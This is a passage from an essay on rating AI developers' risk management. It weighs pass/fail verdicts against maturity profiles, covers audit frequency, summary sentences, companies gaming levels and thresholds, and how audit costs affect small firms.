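A pass-or-fail rating suits regulators and large buyers, who often have to make a yes-or-no decision. But it hides how far a company is from the floor and how it performs in areas without one. Both companies have weak safeguards, yet Wrenfield passes. Experts also disagree about where floors belong. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Traditional risk management sometimes lets a company accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, a principle called "globally at least equivalent".

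An insurer can use the profile to see that nobody has audited Wrenfield's safeguards, and ask for an audit before setting a price. But the profile has no overall verdict, and readers can miss how its rows depend on each other. For example, Wrenfield's safety lead can stop any release, but the company is only at level 2 for knowing its risks, so she may never learn of a danger that would justify stopping one.

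The dates will differ because some evidence becomes outdated faster. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough check of governance once or twice a year, a review after events such as launches and incidents, and continuous monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a product's settings. They also want audit reports to list what the auditors did not examine and why, and a profile should do the same.

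### Is a profile too complicated for the public?

Five questions with three entries each, for nine companies, would give readers 135 entries to compare. Most people will not read them, and if the rater does not publish a summary, a journalist will probably average the levels.

A rater can put a pass or fail and one plain sentence above the profile. Larkmoor's sentence might be, "It has a detailed safety plan but launched a model before finishing the tests." Charts can help too, and ORR's *Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3)* describes spreadsheets that turn levels on all 26 criteria into radar and bar charts. A chart for AI companies would also have to distinguish audited levels from claimed ones, perhaps with solid and hollow bars.

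The summary sentence gives the rater a lot of influence because many readers will remember nothing else. The rater should therefore set the rule for writing it before scoring any company. For example, the sentence could always mention any floor the company failed or, if it failed none, its lowest level.

### Do precise levels invite gaming?

Companies will game the scale to some extent. If level 4 requires one stop or drill a year, many companies will hold exactly one drill, and probably an easy one. But even an easy drill requires a company to build a release system that waits for the safety director's approval, and that system remains in place after the drill. The auditor can make the drill harder by choosing the date and the invented test result.

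Vague levels are no safer, because if a level requires "substantial" authority, a company can work on persuading the grader instead of changing its release system. Brundage and colleagues recommend lasting goals with flexible practices. For example, a standard could always require that someone can stop an unsafe release, but change the drill that tests this every year.

Setting the thresholds between levels is harder. Naik and colleagues found that the agents' levels depended on the thresholds, not on the scoring weights. Companies would therefore have good reason to lobby for easier thresholds, and little reason to improve after passing one if the next is far away. The board that oversees RM3, which includes rail companies, made many of the higher levels more demanding in 2019 and warned that some existing assessments would change. An AI standard will need similar revisions, and a board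 willing to make them even when its own members object.

### Who can afford an audit?

A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 5% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. If a scale requires an audit for its top level, that level partly measures how much money a company has.

Existing ratings already favour rich companies, which can pay policy staff to write long frameworks. On the stop-authority scale, a small company can reach level 4 with its own records, though its profile will show that nobody has audited them. It could also pay for a narrow audit of the one or two questions its customers care about most, as Wrenfield did. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to carry out audits, which would increase the supply of auditors and might lower the price of an audit.

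How much checking a company needs should also depend on its exposure. Brundage and colleagues accept that lower assurance may be enough where a mistaken audit would do less harm. If Wrenfield's models are weak, its customers and regulators may not need more than level 4. If its models are among the most capable, customers and regulators should insist on an audit even if the company is small, because a cyberattack does the same damage whether the developer earns $20 million a year or $10 billion.
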